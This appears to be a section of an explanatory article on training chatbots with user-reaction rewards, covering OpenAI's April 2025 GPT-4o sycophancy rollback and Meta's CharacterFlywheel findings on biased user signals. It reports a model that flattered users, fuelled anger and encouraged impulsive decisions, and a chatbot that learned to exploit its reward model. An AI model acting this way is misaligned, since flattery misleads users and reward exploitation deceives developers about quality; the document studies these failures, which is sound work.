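OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

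One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. Others involved memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also says user feedback can favour agreeable replies, which probably amplified the problem.

When a model trains on a weighted sum of rewards, several changes that each look harmless can together make it favour flattery. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.6 higher than a flattering one on the main signal. If the thumbs-based reward adds 0.4 to the flattering reply's score, the honest reply still scores 0.2 higher. If some other change adds 0.3 instead, the honest reply scores 0.3 higher. With both changes, the flattering reply scores 0.1 higher, and training starts to favour it. Adding a reward also reduces the other rewards'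 share of the total weight. In Han and colleagues' aggressive version, helpfulness had 54% of the total weight, down from 70% in the baseline.

OpenAI did not publish its weights or a version trained without the thumbs-based reward, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The episode is therefore good evidence that such a reward can contribute to a serious failure, but not that it would have caused one alone.

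OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good. The small group of users who tried the new version liked it, though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, and it sided with the users. But the user trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, the same signal that the new reward encouraged, so they were unlikely to reveal a flaw that users rewarded, just as BlenderBot 3x's reward model was unlikely to detect its own mistakes.

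OpenAI first responded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it collected and used feedback. In a copy of the statement on its forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it also admitted that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its later account, OpenAI added plans to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when user trials looked good.

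### Using reactions only to rank replies

Meta's developers of AI characters reached a more cautious conclusion about user reactions than Han and colleagues did. Nie and colleagues trained user-signal models for hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. The predictions for thumbs-up and continuation agreed well with their main reward model about which versions of the chatbot were better. Even so, they judged user-signal models unsuitable for direct optimisation in reinforcement learning, because of four biases:

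- Users often don't react when the bot asks what they mean, but give a thumbs-up to the answer that follows. The model therefore prefers long answers to clarifying questions.
- Many thumbs-up come at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Nie and colleagues compare the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy.
- Some uses, such as romantic role-play, have a different ratio of positive to negative reactions from others, such as making images. The model can predict reactions by recognising the use, without judging the reply.
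- The model pays too much attention to how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little to the latest reply.

The researchers still used the thumbs-up and continuation models, but only to help the main reward model rank replies when building training data. The chatbot wrote several replies to a message, and the best one became an example to imitate if its score was high enough.

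Ranking replies to the same message removes part of the third and fourth biases. If the reward model adds 0.5 to the score of every reply in a romantic conversation, the order of the replies stays the same. The first two biases remain, because one reply may ask a question or say goodbye while another doesn't.

However, ranking limits how far these biases can change the chatbot in one round. If 1% of its replies contain an unnecessary goodbye and the developer always picks the best of four, at most about 4% of the chosen replies can contain one. The limit is weaker over many rounds, because training on those choices makes goodbyes more common among the next candidates. Han and colleagues also picked the best of four, but over roughly 10,000 training steps. The number of rounds and the developer's checks between them therefore matter as well as the method.

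Even a reward model trained on annotators' preferences can give misleading scores when a chatbot is optimized too heavily against it. According to the reward model, the twelfth version of Meta's character model won 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor on user conversations, but only 43.7% on internal conversations. When users tried it, one measure of engagement barely changed and the other fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had learned to exploit the reward model, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

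Some unwanted habits come from the prompts rather than the reward. In one experiment, researchers removed emojis from every reply before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not directly raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 in 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. The researchers had to clean up the prompts as well as the reward model's input.

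Nie and colleagues' CharacterFlywheel paper came out in March 2026, eight months after Han and colleagues' paper, but it covers models that Meta released between July 2024 and April 2025, so it is not a later assessment of the heart experiment. The products also differ. Han and colleagues studied a general assistant, while CharacterFlywheel covers a set of characters for social chat. Nie and colleagues describe the use of user signals in reinforcement learning as an open question.
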